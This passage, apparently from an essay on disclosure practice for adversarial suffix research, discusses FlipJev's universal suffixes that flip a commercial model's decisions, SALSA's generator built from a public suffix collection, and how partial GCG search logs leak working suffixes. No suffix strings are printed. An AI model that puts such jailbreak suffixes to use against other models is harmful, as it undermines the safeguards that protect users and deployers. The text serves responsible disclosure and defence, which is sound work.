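*FlipJev* (2026) is an example of fuller disclosure. The researchers found universal suffixes that change the decisions of a commercial model from TypeSafe. Before publishing, they sent the company the suffixes, the exact inputs and the model's responses so that it could replay every case. They also plan to release the suffixes so that defenders can test against them. They argue that the risk is limited because the suffixes don't extract data or produce harmful text, and affect only systems in which an attacker can already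 write content. That argument is reasonable for suffixes that flip a decision, but it wouldn't justify publishing one that gets a model to explain how to make a weapon.

Published suffixes can also help people attack models that the original researchers never tested. *SALSA* (2026) uses a public collection from Ben-Tov and colleagues to build a program that generates new suffixes. The collection's 1,686 strings came from small Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, none of which the new program attacked. The collection includes unfinished suffixes from the middle of GCG runs, and many of those are effective too. A developer that withholds its final suffix but publishes the full search log therefore still reveals much of what it meant to withhold. It can instead publish the loss curves without the strings.

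Keeping the strings private does little to stop a skilled attacker, who can download the model and repeat the search in a few hours. It does more to stop people who would only copy and paste them. So it makes sense to publish the success rates and settings, and to give the strings privately to hosting companies, developers of related models and researchers who want to check the result.

A developer that finds a suffix before release can also retrain the model until the suffix stops working, and then publish the suffix as a test case for others. Before publishing, the developer should try it on other public models, because it may still work on them.
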